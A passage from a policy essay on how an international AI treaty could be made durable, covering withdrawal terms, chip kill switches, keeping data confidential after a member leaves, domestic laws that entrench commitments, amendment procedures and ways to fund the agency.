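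Suppliers could add conditions of their own. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to require that safeguards continue to apply to it. Companies could sell AI chips to members on similar terms. They would have trouble collecting the chips from an unwilling government, but they could stop supplying replacements.

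Scher and colleagues go much further. During the 12 months' notice in their draft, the departing state would have to hand over or destroy its AI chips and chip-making machines. Even after it left, it could face force, which the draft allows as a last resort. They say they found no such requirement in earlier withdrawal clauses. A government leaving to train a bigger model would be unlikely to cooperate.

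They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries. Neither would depend on the goodwill of a government that wanted to leave the agreement. But a switch would let an enemy disable a country's data centres in a war, and it would be an obvious target for hackers.

Inspectors and governments will still know what they have seen after a member leaves an AI treaty. OPCW inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job, and the treaty could similarly make members' duty of confidentiality continue after withdrawal, though a hostile government might ignore it. It is hard to prove that nobody has copied a file, so it would be safer if no government ever received another's training data or weights. The parties could keep such files only in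 the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, and agree to erase them when any party gives notice of withdrawal.

The agency's own tests would need protection too, because a record of how evaluators got a model to help with a weapon is close to a set of instructions. A departing state would keep every model it had trained lawfully.

### Making promises harder to break

A government can make its commitments harder to break, though not irreversible, by increasing the number of people who would have to agree to break them. For example, it could write them into domestic law before ratifying the agreement. President Biden regulated AI by executive order in 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. By contrast, later presidents could not cancel the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals by executive order, because Congress had written it into the Clean Air Act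 in 1990. The law also required the phase-out to speed up whenever the Montreal Protocol's members accelerated theirs.

The United States would also have avoided its three-year delay over chemical inspections if it had passed the necessary laws first. The European Union already has such a law for AI, the AI Act, but companies are pressing to loosen it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that dozens of firms asked the EU in 2025 to delay the act.

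A law can also restrict withdrawal from a treaty. In 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or a new act of Congress. It could do the same for an AI treaty, although courts might side with a president who claimed the power to withdraw alone.

A government can also bind companies to duties that remain after it leaves office. In 2012 Facebook accepted a 20-year order from the Federal Trade Commission over its users' privacy. Seven years later, under a different president, the commission fined the company $5 billion for breaking it. An American AI company could accept a similar order to admit outside evaluators, which would be much firmer than a voluntary promise. An assessment cited by Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that companies had on average carried out only 53% of what they promised the White House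 on AI. Nobody seems to have used an order like Facebook's to carry out an international duty on AI, and a later government could still forbid the company to admit foreign evaluators.

Review conferences have a mixed record. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty used one in 1995 to make the treaty permanent, but the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Scher and colleagues propose one every three years for an AI treaty and accept that this may be too slow. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double nine times between conferences, growing about 500-fold. A conference could reconsider the treaty's purpose, but updating the treaty's technical limits would need a faster procedure.

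The main convention on safety at sea has an amendment procedure that works well. Most technical amendments take effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage do. Parties do not have to ratify these amendments, so a legislature cannot delay one by failing to act. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower its compute threshold by a set fraction every year. But if its drafters replaced merchant tonnage with computing power in the objection rule, the United States could probably block any change alone.

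Money is the easiest thing for a later government to withhold without formally leaving. Members' assessed dues have kept the IAEA running for almost 70 years, but they depend on national budgets, and the United States has often paid the UN system late. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills avoid this by directly charging any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year. An AI agency could charge buyers of advanced chips in the same way, though no one has tried this. Most of those chips are in the United States, which never joined the oil funds.
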